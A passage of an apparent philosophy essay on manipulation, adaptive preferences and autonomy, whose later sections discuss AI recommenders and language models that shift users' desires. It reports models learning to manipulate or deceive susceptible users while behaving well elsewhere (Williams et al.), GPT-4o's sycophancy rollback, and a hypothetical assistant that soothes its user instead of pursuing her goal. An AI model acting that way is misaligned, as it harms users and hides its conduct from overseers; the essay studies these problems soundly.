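But resistance can be a poor guide to whether a desire is a person's own. A boy whose parents force him to practise the violin may resist every lesson and grow up to be a devoted violinist. If we read Christman's test literally, his love of music isn't his own. A persuader can also weaken a person's resistance. David Enoch objects in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) that a woman who has grown up under severe enough oppression won't resist anything, so Christman has to count her as autonomous. Christman could answer that her upbringing prevents her from reflecting properly,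 but nearly every upbringing makes some thoughts harder to have than others.

Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, gave the best-known example of an instilled character in 1995. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers to study Ann and make Beth like her. Overnight, they secretly give Beth Ann's values and remove the values that compete with them. Beth wakes up with a passion for philosophy and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of her new values.

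Ann and Beth now have the same values and endorse them equally, but Mele thought that only Ann was autonomous. She had been able to examine and revise her values as they developed, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mind and left her practically unable to give up the values they instilled. For Mele, then, autonomy depends on more than a person's present state of mind. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* lists Christman and Mele among several writers who think a person is autonomous only if they have not been manipulated in certain ways in the past.

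Childhood is the obvious difficulty, because parents also give children values they never agreed to, yet nobody concludes that all adults lack autonomy. But the dean's people overrode Beth's mature character, whereas a small child has little capacity for self-control to bypass. In later work, Mele asks how an ordinary child first becomes morally responsible for anything, and whether imaginary "instant agents" need a history to be responsible for what they do.

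It is less clear how much the dean's intention matters. Suppose a rare fever, rather than the dean, had given Beth the same values overnight. The fever would have bypassed her self-control just as completely, so on Mele's account her new passion seems no more her own. Other writers put more weight on the relation between people. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Michael Garnett (2015) argues that a form of freedom he calls social autonomy explains what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and fanciful cases of manipulation. On such a view, Beth might have a complaint against the dean that she wouldn't have against the fever, even though her state of mind is the same.

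### When injustice has shaped the preference

Enoch, an Israeli philosopher, turns this sort of complaint into a criterion. His main concern is consent, which can make it permissible to take someone's property or operate on them. He thinks consent matters because autonomy does, and he distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word, and nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments.

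Enoch discusses a woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She makes the choice herself, so she is sovereign, and she may also approve of her preference, and approve of approving of it. Enoch thinks this approval would show how deep her oppression goes, not that the preference is her own. He also thinks we can't object simply to what she prefers, because if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new ones would still not be fully autonomous. Beth's new industriousness is a fair example of this.

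Enoch proposes that a preference is not fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox whose grapes grow too high may have changed his mind for a bad reason, but nobody has wronged him. Enoch imagines instead that the fox was entitled to some grapes he could easily reach, and that Aesop took them away because he needed the story. If the fox stops wanting those grapes, his new preference lacks autonomy.

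The two foxes can go through exactly the same process, so Enoch's criterion separates cases that Elster would put together. The separation is easiest to accept if we think about how others may act on the preference. When nature put the grapes out of reach, a passer-by who eats them has no reason to apologise to a fox who doesn't want them. But Aesop can hardly defend what he did to the other fox by saying that it no longer minds. Enoch goes further, because he thinks this fox's consent is defective even towards people who had nothing to do with the theft. In his example, a music lover turns to philosophy after someone lies to her about her talent. If she then lets you take her instruments, her consent may not fully count, even if you weren't the liar.

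*Consent and the formation of preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a similar problem that can arise without anyone lying. A patient agrees to risky surgery because everything in her society, from films to school lessons, has taught her that only productive lives are valuable. The surgeon didn't create this belief, but we might feel that her consent is not fully effective.

Enoch adds that autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference. He also allows that an injustice can be incidental. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the man learns to love playing it, that love is still his own. People can also make a preference their own later by endorsing it, perhaps once they understand how they got it, though Enoch thinks the motives behind the endorsement must be free of the same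 problem. And a defect in someone's consent doesn't by itself give others a reason to interfere.

Richard Pettigrew offers counterexamples in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024). In one, a gay man in a homophobic society values self-sufficiency and would rather fight his oppression alone. Since he can't succeed alone, he reluctantly joins a group of activists, and over the years he comes to prefer working with them even to succeeding by himself. Injustice changed his preference by closing off the option he wanted, but Pettigrew would hesitate to say that he no longer acts autonomously. Enoch might reply that the man has since made the preference his own. That seems plausible, but Enoch's account would then depend mostly on an idea that he admits he hasn't fully worked out.

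Pettigrew also worries that the criterion is circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, where each sex comes to want what it gets. For Enoch, whether these desires are autonomous depends on whether the society is oppressive, but that depends partly on whether people get what they autonomously want. This is Galbraith's problem on a larger scale, because the society creates the wants it then satisfies.

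The circle is less troubling when the persuader is one person, because we can often identify the wrong separately, such as Aesop's taking the fox's grapes or the liar's lie. Secretly instilling a desire is a harder case for Enoch, because he says that the injustice can't consist in the attack on autonomy it is supposed to explain. If the only thing wrong with brainwashing Beth is that her new values aren't her own, he can't use that wrong to explain why they aren't. He needs another wrong, such as interfering with her brain without permission.

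### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. People who see what someone is trying to do to them can take it into account when they decide, but a manipulator exploits people's weaknesses without their knowledge. This is close to Colburn's idea of covert influence, although Colburn's test is whether an explanation *has* to stay hidden, while theirs is only whether the influence is hidden.

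Michael Klenk argued that manipulation can be done openly. A mother who wants her son to visit may sigh about how little time she has left. They both know what she is doing, but he feels guilty and goes. According to Klenk, manipulators share a kind of carelessness. They want to produce an effect and don't care whether their method shows the other person any reasons for it.

The example of the guilty son is a good reason to doubt that all manipulation is hidden. But Klenk's alternative describes the persuader, and may tell us little about the desire. Suppose a doctor shows a patient accurate evidence about smoking only because evidence works on him, and would have used hypnosis if that had been quicker. She is careless in Klenk's sense. The patient has still learned something true and stopped wanting cigarettes because of it, and it would be strange to call his new preference less his own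 because of what she would otherwise have done. But a well-meaning hypnotist might care about her patient's reasons and still leave him with a desire he can't explain.

### Five ways to keep an engineer

An engineer works in a small town. She would most like a job in the capital, would next like to stay where she is, and would least like to go back to university. Here are five ways she might end up content to stay:

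1. Her employer shows her accurate figures for salaries, rents and commuting in the capital. She checks them and decides that she prefers the town.
2. Her employer sends her to a relaxation class, where a hypnotist secretly gives her a love of the town.
3. A firm in the capital offers her a job. Her employer intercepts the letter and tells her that the firm has stopped hiring, and over the next year she stops wanting to go.
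4. Her father falls ill and she has to stay near him. She asks a hypnotist to cure her of longing for the capital, and not to tell her how.
5. Her employer's hypnotist secretly gives her the wish to be someone who is content with what she has. She then deliberately trains herself to love the town.

| What happened | Whose intention explains the change? | Does she know the cause? | Would her preference survive disclosure? | Elster's reversal test | Where it belongs |
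|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate figures | Her employer's explains why she saw them, but her own judgment did the rest | Yes | Yes | Passes | Learning |
| Secret hypnosis | Her employer's | No | Possibly, if her taste has changed | Passes | Manipulation |
| Hidden job offer | Her employer's | No | Probably not, if Elster is right that such changes reverse | Fails, judged by the options she believes she has | Sour grapes that someone else arranged |
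| Hypnosis at her request | Her own | She knows what she asked for, but not the method | Probably | Passes if she becomes indifferent, fails if she now prefers the town | Character planning with help |
| Instilled wish to be content | Her own, and behind it her employer's | She knows that she trained herself, but not why she wanted to | Uncertain | Passes | Planning that began as manipulation |

The accurate figures cause no difficulty as long as they are complete. But if her employer shows her the rents and leaves out the salaries, he has misdescribed the options she is choosing between, even if every figure is true. Although he has given her only evidence, this is closer to hiding the job offer than to informing her.

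When the hypnotist works in secret, telling her afterwards what he did may settle less than Crisp and Colburn hoped. Like the filmgoer, she might repudiate her love of the town or find other reasons for it. But she might also be glad of it. If the hypnotist was thorough, he produced that gladness too, so it can't show that the preference is hers. Christman's question is more useful here, provided we ask it about the woman as she was before the class.

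Hiding the job offer does to the engineer what closing the road did to the labourers, and neither case fits clearly into Elster's classification. Enoch's Aesop does much the same to the fox. The employer wrongs the engineer by lying and by keeping her letter, and we can identify both wrongs without deciding whether her new preference is autonomous.

Disclosure also works differently here, because telling her the truth means telling her that the job was available, which removes the cause of the change as well as revealing it. If her longing comes back, we can't tell whether she has rejected the manipulation or responded to having the option again. If it doesn't, that may be because she has made friends in the meantime and learned to like the place.

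Enoch would also ask exactly which options she prefers to which. If she still longs for the capital but would rather stay in the town than be a student, her preferences haven't adapted, and she has chosen the best option she thinks she has. Her employer has still wronged her. She agreed to stay rather than go back to university, but she never agreed to have only those two options.

The engineer who asks for hypnosis is like the planner in Colburn's footnote who lets an expert use covert methods on him. Colburn still counts this as character planning, because the planner makes the decision openly, even if the methods are covert. Mele similarly makes an exception for people who arrange to have their self-control bypassed.

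Enoch, by contrast, considers people who deliberately manipulate themselves so that they won't be autonomous later. He thinks they aren't fully autonomous afterwards, though he finds such cases complicated. But the engineer wants to be content near her father, not to lose control of her life, so Colburn's view seems to fit her case better, at least while the hypnotist does only what she asked. If he also makes her stop caring about her career, which she didn't request, that change belongs with secret hypnosis.

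It would also matter whether she can change her mind. Her father may recover within a year, and she would have more control if she could then ask the hypnotist to undo his work than if her contentment were permanent. But if the hypnosis works thoroughly, she won't want to ask, so she might plan ahead by having a friend remind her, on an agreed date, of what she used to want.

The instilled wish to be content is the hardest case to recognise. If we watched only the engineer, we would see someone notice a frustration, form a second-order desire and patiently act on it, which is what Elster admired in the Stoic. Harry Frankfurt's theory holds that people act freely when their desires are arranged in the right way. The philosopher Taylor Cyr describes a popular objection to it, that a manipulator can also produce that arrangement.

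She can't easily correct this by reflecting on her love of the town either, because she will judge that love by a wish that came from the hypnotist. Enoch requires that the motives for endorsing a preference themselves be sound, which rules out this endorsement but brings back the regress that troubled Elster. Telling her about the hypnotist might remove the wish but leave the love of the town, which by then rests on months of habit. It is unclear whether she should count that love as her own, since she knowingly worked to develop it but wouldn't have started without him.

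### How a secretly installed desire passes Elster's test

The secretly hypnotised engineer passes Elster's reversal test for the same reason as the fox whom an advertiser persuaded to prefer strawberries. Her feasible set hasn't changed, since she could take a job in the capital throughout. She can pass the test even after an option disappears.

Suppose the hypnotist works on her in March, and the only firm that would employ her in the capital closes in June. A colleague who never met the hypnotist also wants to work there, and by July his desire has faded in the ordinary way.

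| | January | April | July, after the firm closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Capital, town, university | Town, capital, university | Town, capital, university |
| Her colleague | Capital, town, university | Capital, town, university | Town, capital, university |

A natural test of the closure's effect is to compare each person's preferences in April, before the firm closed, with those in July. The colleague fails because he preferred the capital in April and prefers the town in July. The engineer passes because her ranking hasn't changed. The two want the same things in July, but the test raises doubts only about the colleague, even though he is the one nobody manipulated.

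If the observer compared January with July instead, the engineer would fail as well. But a third engineer who had changed her mind in March after reading accurate figures about the capital would also fail. From the longer comparison, the observer could tell that something had changed the ranking, but not whether it was evidence or hypnosis. A skilled hypnotist could still avoid detection by making the engineer indifferent between the capital and the town, which the test allows.

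The more firmly someone fixes a desire, the better the desire does on this test, because a ranking that never responds to anything can't reverse when the options change. A firmly fixed desire also does better on Elster's test of freedom. In April the engineer wants to stay, is free to leave, and knows it, so Elster would correctly conclude that she doesn't have sour grapes.

This is not a fault in the tests if we use them only to look for the effects of missing options. But Elster proposed the ban on reversals as a limit on how *autonomous* preferences may change, and a preference can stay within that limit even if the person who holds it had no part in forming it. To find out whether the engineer's preference is autonomous, we would have to ask what happened at the relaxation class.

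## AI systems that change what people want (2019 to the present)

A recommender system, which picks the next song or video for each user, can change what people want even if nobody at the company means it to. In the relaxation class example, by contrast, an employer who wanted the engineer to stay was behind the hypnotist. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned of this danger from recommender systems in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) repeats his point that a system can predict people better if it makes them more predictable.

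Suppose a music service correctly predicts a listener's next choice 60 per cent of the time, and a year later 90 per cent. The service may have learned her taste, or her taste may have narrowed and become easier to predict. Ashton and Franklin point out that these explanations are hard to tell apart because the company sees only what she plays.

### Second-order desires in recommender systems

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, proposed a new field to study how AI systems change preferences. They thought the field would need to consider second-order desires and how people want their preferences to be formed. A man may wish he liked opera but not want a hypnotist to make him like it.

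They used Colburn's account of covert influence to decide which processes are acceptable. On their reading, it rules out manipulation and induced addiction but permits learning and character planning. They summarize Colburn a little loosely, though, as objecting to preferences that people can't explain because they were unaware of the process. That standard would make nearly everything a recommender does suspect. For Colburn, an influence is covert only if it has to stay hidden. Most listeners don't know that they like a song because a service has played it to them forty times, but many would go on liking it if someone told them, so this influence isn't covert.

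Ashton and Franklin applied the idea to proposals for making recommenders safer. One proposal was to penalize a system for shifting people's preferences in ways that random recommendations wouldn't have. Ashton and Franklin objected that some users welcome the shift. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and would welcome a recipe service that brought this about. No analysis of what caused the change can distinguish it from an unwelcome one, so the system needs information about which preferences people want to have. Even a guilty pleasure is ambiguous evidence of this, because someone who is embarrassed by a film may not want to stop enjoying it.

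They suggested that a recommender ask users for permission before changing their desires. Film ratings already warn people about what they are going to see, and a recommender could similarly warn them about how it expects to change them. They acknowledged that a system could first change a user's second-order desires, and then change the rest with the user's full permission. This is the case of the engineer who instills a wish to be content, and they left open how easily a recommender could produce such a wish.

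### A model in which the AI can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) says how good that was. The model by Carroll and colleagues also includes the person's cognitive state θ, meaning their preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action can change θ as well as the world, and the score depends on θ:

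> The next state and the next θ follow the probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and the score is R_θ(s, a, s′).

They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The same event may score differently before and after θ changes, so the system's designer has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. The ordinary Bob scores being shown them at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. Here, doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The table compares two three-step plans, starting with the ordinary Bob, under the eight scoring rules that the researchers consider.

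| Who scores each step | Always show | Never show | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 | Show |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob at that step, but the system may not change him | Forbidden | 0 | Do nothing |
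| Bob at that step, looking only one step ahead | −100 at the first step | 0 | Do nothing |
| Whichever Bob the designers trust | −300 or 300 | 0 | Depends on the designers |
| Both Bobs, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Forbidden, since the ordinary Bob loses 300 | 0 | Do nothing |

Five of the rules protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues find a weakness in each. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, a system scored by his initial preferences is rewarded for keeping him one, and for converting him again if he loses interest. The same rule fails Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. The system encourages him because the original Derek approves, and he ends up miserable. A system that looks one step ahead is drawn to clickbait, and would have helped the woman who traded away her bread and wine to accept every exchange.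 The rules that forbid harmful change often permit nothing. Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, is an exception. Every later Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so even the strictest rule lets the system encourage either career.

Planning further ahead has its own danger. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a change is permanent and raises a person's average score even slightly, a system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, if a user gets 5 points of enjoyment a day and could be turned into someone who gets 6, but would lose 100 points in the process, the gain makes up for the loss after 100 days. A system that plans further ahead than that will make the change, regardless of what the user thinks of it now.

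They also observe that the same numbers fit a different story, in which the conspiracy theories are replaced with a gym that Bob hates until he gets used to it. Many people would then want the system to persist. Elster hoped to tell good changes from bad ones by their history, but at this level of detail the two histories are identical. We would need to know how the system changed Bob's mind, for instance whether it gave him evidence.

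Character planning barely appears in the model, because these functions score only actions and their results, while a planner has a view about the change from one set of desires to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that letting people score the change itself might capture autonomy better.

### Proposals in 2026 for limiting preference change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is futile to try to stop AI systems from influencing preferences. They object that the strictest of Carroll's rules will usually recommend doing nothing, and propose five limits on influence instead:

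1. The system should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
2. The person should endorse the course of events when they look back on it.
3. The person's preferences should not move too far from where they would otherwise have been.
4. The system should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
5. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

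Kanwal and Tran call these limits "meta-preferences", but designers would set them, so they aren't second-order desires in Elster's sense.

A person's later judgment of how they changed is a weak safeguard by itself, because a system that changes someone thoroughly also changes how they judge. The third limit is meant to prevent this. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences at each moment with those expected under some baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor, and cap both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. If someone's liking for long articles, on a ten-point scale, falls below the baseline by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points over four weeks, the gaps add up to 5, so a limit of 4 on the sum would stop the system in the last week.

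However, they compare *expected* preferences, and averages can miss large changes. For example, a recommender might have an even chance of moving a political moderate from 0 to either −8 or 8 on a scale from −10 to 10. Her expected position would still be 0, so this measure would show no influence. A better measure would compare the whole range of outcomes.

The baseline is also a problem. Kanwal and Tran concede that leaving people's preferences alone isn't good enough when those preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. For example, a tutoring system that kept close to what the girl in Nussbaum's village would have wanted without it would never interest her in school.

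In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues, much as Galbraith did, that if a system can satisfy wants it helped to create, their satisfaction is little evidence of how well people are doing. Ruan would instead measure lasting capabilities to flourish, which, as with Nussbaum, requires a view about what flourishing is. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) includes drift in users' values and goals among the long-term effects of AI that researchers still need to measure.

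### Persuasion by a speaker that need not believe anything

Elster claimed that preachers could change what workers wanted only if they believed their own sermons. Language models are a useful test of this claim because a researcher can tell the same model to argue either side of an issue. Even if models have something like beliefs, those beliefs can't explain why a model persuades people of whichever side it is assigned.

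In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw them out sympathetically, did worse than the plain one. Training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

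Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models and people persuade in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could win bonuses of up to £1,000 and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies, debaters or not, had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

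The AI's advantage came from volume. A debater wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for such signs of conviction didn't reduce its lead.

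A persuader can therefore change opinions without being sincere. These experiments don't show that sincerity is useless, because the debaters may not have been sincere either. They voted for the positions they expected to argue best, not the ones they held. To find out what sincerity adds, we would still need to compare the believing preacher with the actor.

Elster could instead make the narrower claim that insincerity fails when people detect it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide some evidence against a version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot for everyday tasks over eight weeks. For some, it slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. These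 people easily recognized that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but the conversation changed their attitudes about ten times as much as the hidden arguments changed the first group's.

People can notice that someone is trying to persuade them without noticing that the persuader doesn't believe what they say, so these results don't quite rule out Elster's fallback position. The two groups also differed in more than secrecy. Four in ten people in the hidden group never encountered the subject, and a typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even so, people in the hidden group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

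*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) keeps the setting more constant. In a shopping experiment, 55.5 per cent of people chose a sponsored product after a chatbot promoted it, although they had been warned and the product carried a label. When the researchers told the model to conceal that it was selling, 40.7 per cent chose one. If hidden influence is often weaker than open influence, theories that define manipulation by its secrecy will exclude some of the most effective methods.

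The table shows what the largest experiments measured and how long the effects lasted.

| Experiment | What people reported or did | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Agreement with a political statement | About 9 to 12 points for the largest commercial models | 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), opinions | Agreement with a political statement | 12.9 points among people surveyed again | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
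| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations | How much of a £1 bonus they gave to charity | 21 pence more than after an unrelated chat | No detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | Attitude to a basic income | 0.36 standard deviations | Measured only at the time |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden arguments | Attitude to a basic income | 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks, though weekly surveys along the way had detected no effect | Not measured after the study ended |

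Nearly all of this work concerns opinions rather than desires. Someone who comes to agree that the government should build more houses may want nothing new for herself. Testing Elster's claim would require a preacher to try to make workers stop wanting higher wages, and nobody has yet asked a chatbot to do anything like that in a large experiment.

We can't assume that desires follow opinions either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The donations are closer to evidence about desires, since people gave up real money, but someone can give because of a good conversation and care no more about the charity the next day. The later result suggests that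 this is roughly what happened.

Two smaller bodies of work come closer to the subject. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) concerns values rather than policies, and warns that people may not be aware of the influence. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measures a preference directly, finding that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. Because they chose straight away, the choice may have reflected only what was freshest in their minds, so the researchers went on to study a month of daily use with OpenAI. Even a lasting shift would be hard to interpret because, like the labourer who moved to the city, these people may have learned that they like talking to an AI, or may have got used to it and stopped looking for anything better.

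### Changes that nobody intended

In the persuasion experiments, someone told the model what to argue. A system trained on engagement or approval may push people's desires in a particular direction although nobody chose the direction. It could happen like this:

1. A video service tries out many kinds of video on many users.
2. Some users watch angry videos for a little longer, so training makes the system show more of them.
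3. Some of those users acquire a taste for anger and watch longer still.
4. The company retrains the system on the new data, which now favour angry videos more strongly than before.

The users' new taste keeps them watching, and the extra watching leads the system to keep showing them videos that suit it. Elster required anyone who explains a desire by its benefit to someone else to show this kind of feedback. The mechanism is also easier to inspect than the ones Lukes needed for mills and marriages, because the company chose the measure of success and can look up what the system showed each user.

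Carroll and colleagues explain how a system that only picks the best next item might still carry out something like a long campaign to influence users. Companies often train such systems to predict a long-term measure, such as whether a user will still be a customer next month. Each time a company retrains the system on the results of its recommendations, the predictions take into account more of the system's earlier effects on users. In idealized conditions, repeated retraining produces the same behaviour as deliberate long-range planning. Carroll and colleagues add that nobody has studied how far this happens in real services, where conditions are much messier.

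A similar problem arises when developers train language models on people's ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a good rating by being right or by putting the rater in a generous mood. Carroll and colleagues compare this to judging Bob's life by the preferences he ends up with, and think it may help explain why models flatter people.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the reactions of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in average results. Extra safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in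 others. The experiment is evidence of how models come to behave, but because the users were simulated, it does not show whether real people's desires would change.

In April 2025, a milder problem in a deployed system led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model too eager to please. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. Nobody at OpenAI had intended to make the model flatter users, but users had helped to cause this by rewarding answers they liked.

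The evidence from social media and recommenders is older and also indirect. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. They also cite research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. Neither result shows that people's lasting desires changed. Franklin and colleagues mention research in which a system recommended extremist content to keep users engaged, but that concerns what the system offered rather than what users came to want. The evidence therefore supports the feedback explanation well for how AI systems acquire their behaviour, but much less well for how people acquire desires.

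If desires do change in this way, the result isn't quite sour grapes. The change happens without the user's awareness, but nothing has become unavailable and the user has no frustration to relieve. It isn't manipulation in Elster's sense either, because nobody intended it. The company is still responsible for what it does once it knows. A manager who sees that a system is making users angrier, and leaves it running because revenue is up, is no longer like a mill owner who merely happens to profit from despair.

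A recommender might also produce real sour grapes. Suppose a service stops showing a user documentaries because she rarely finishes them. She looks for them a few times, finds none, and wrongly assumes that the service has dropped them. After some months she no longer cares for documentaries. The engineer lost interest in the capital because her employer hid a letter, whereas this user lost interest in documentaries because a calculation about completion rates removed them from view.

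### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has banned some of these practices. Franklin and colleagues quoted an early draft of Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The broader final text, which has applied since February 2025, also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and applies to techniques that either aim to materially distort behaviour or have that effect. The technique must distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

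| Condition in the final text | Closest philosophical idea | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal technique | Crisp's cinema advertisement, or manipulation as hidden influence | Colburn would object only if the influence had to stay hidden in order to explain the desire |
| Or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Klenk's view that manipulation can be open | A technique that emerged from training may have no purpose behind it |
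| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Mele's bypassed self-control | The law protects decisions, while Mele is concerned with values as well |
| Significant harm | None of the main criteria | Secretly instilled values can fail to be a person's own even if they do her good |

The words about effect seem to cover systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. But the technique must still be subliminal or *purposefully* manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear how this applies to flattery a model learned from users' ratings. A court might find the purpose in the developer's decision to keep using a system after learning what it did.

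Article 5's harm condition excludes many of the cases that worried philosophers. In Mele's example, a dean has brainwashers turn Beth into a devoted philosopher, and she may be productive and happy afterward. If the dean had used a chatbot, Beth's lawyers would have to show significant harm, and she would deny any. This limit is reasonable for a law that carries heavy fines, because courts can judge harm more reliably than they can judge whether a desire is someone's own. But it means that complying with Article 5 is no evidence that a system respects autonomy.

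The article also doesn't clearly cover the most effective method in the experiments, which was to give people many claims very quickly. This method isn't subliminal, and it may be deceptive if the claims are false and someone intended them to be. But if most of the claims are true, a person who can't check 37 of them in a quarter of an hour has lost an argument, not been deceived.

### When the user asks to be changed

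People may also ask an AI system to change them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18 per cent of respondents objected to AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions, though someone who asks to be influenced has made that decision themselves. Respondents sometimes qualified other preferences with phrases such as "unless otherwise asked".

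Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order her a burger. Her first instruction is precommitment, since it limits what she can get without changing her appetite. Asking the assistant to help her lose the appetite would be character planning, perhaps by having it find vegetable dishes she might come to love and remind her how well she slept after eating them.

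If she asks for this, the assistant's involvement doesn't make it objectionable, just as the hypnotist's didn't when the engineer asked to be cured of her longing for the capital. An AI system could be a patient and inexpensive helper of this kind, but three things can go wrong.

The assistant may not pursue the goal Alice gave it. In a second version of the story, developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health turns out to be easier than changing her diet, so the assistant soothes them, and she ends up eating badly with an easy conscience. She is content, but her request can't make this contentment planned, because she asked for nearly the opposite change.

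The wish may also have come from the assistant. Suppose that for months it has praised self-discipline whenever Alice mentioned food, because she rated those answers highly. She then asks to become more disciplined. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes how a system can obtain someone's explicit approval even though its relationship with them may have compromised that approval. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) similarly argues that surface consent isn't evidence of autonomy, because gentle repetition can make a course of action feel like the user's own. This is Elster's regress again, except that one company may now supply both the wish and the means of fulfilling it.

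Alice may also change her mind, so when she asks for the burger, the assistant has to decide whether she is having the lapse she warned it about or has sincerely reconsidered. Carroll and colleagues discuss a condition that Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, that people should approve of the influence both before and after it. Alice's request counts as approval beforehand, and her later satisfaction would count as approval afterward. The condition rules out the soothing assistant, since the original Alice would have been horrified, but it permits the change even if the assistant also planted the original wish. It doesn't settle what the assistant should do partway through, when Alice wants the burger despite having approved the plan earlier. One solution is for her to decide at the start how she can call the plan off, for example by asking to stop and then asking again a day later.

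The change Alice requests is therefore character planning if the wish for it was already her own, the assistant does what she asked and no more, and she keeps some way of stopping it. The last two conditions depend on how the assistant is designed. The first raises the old problem of where desires come from. Elster's villagers left no record of how they came to want so little, but if Alice has kept her conversations, she can look up whether she or the assistant first mentioned discipline, though she still won't know whether she would have thought of it anyway.
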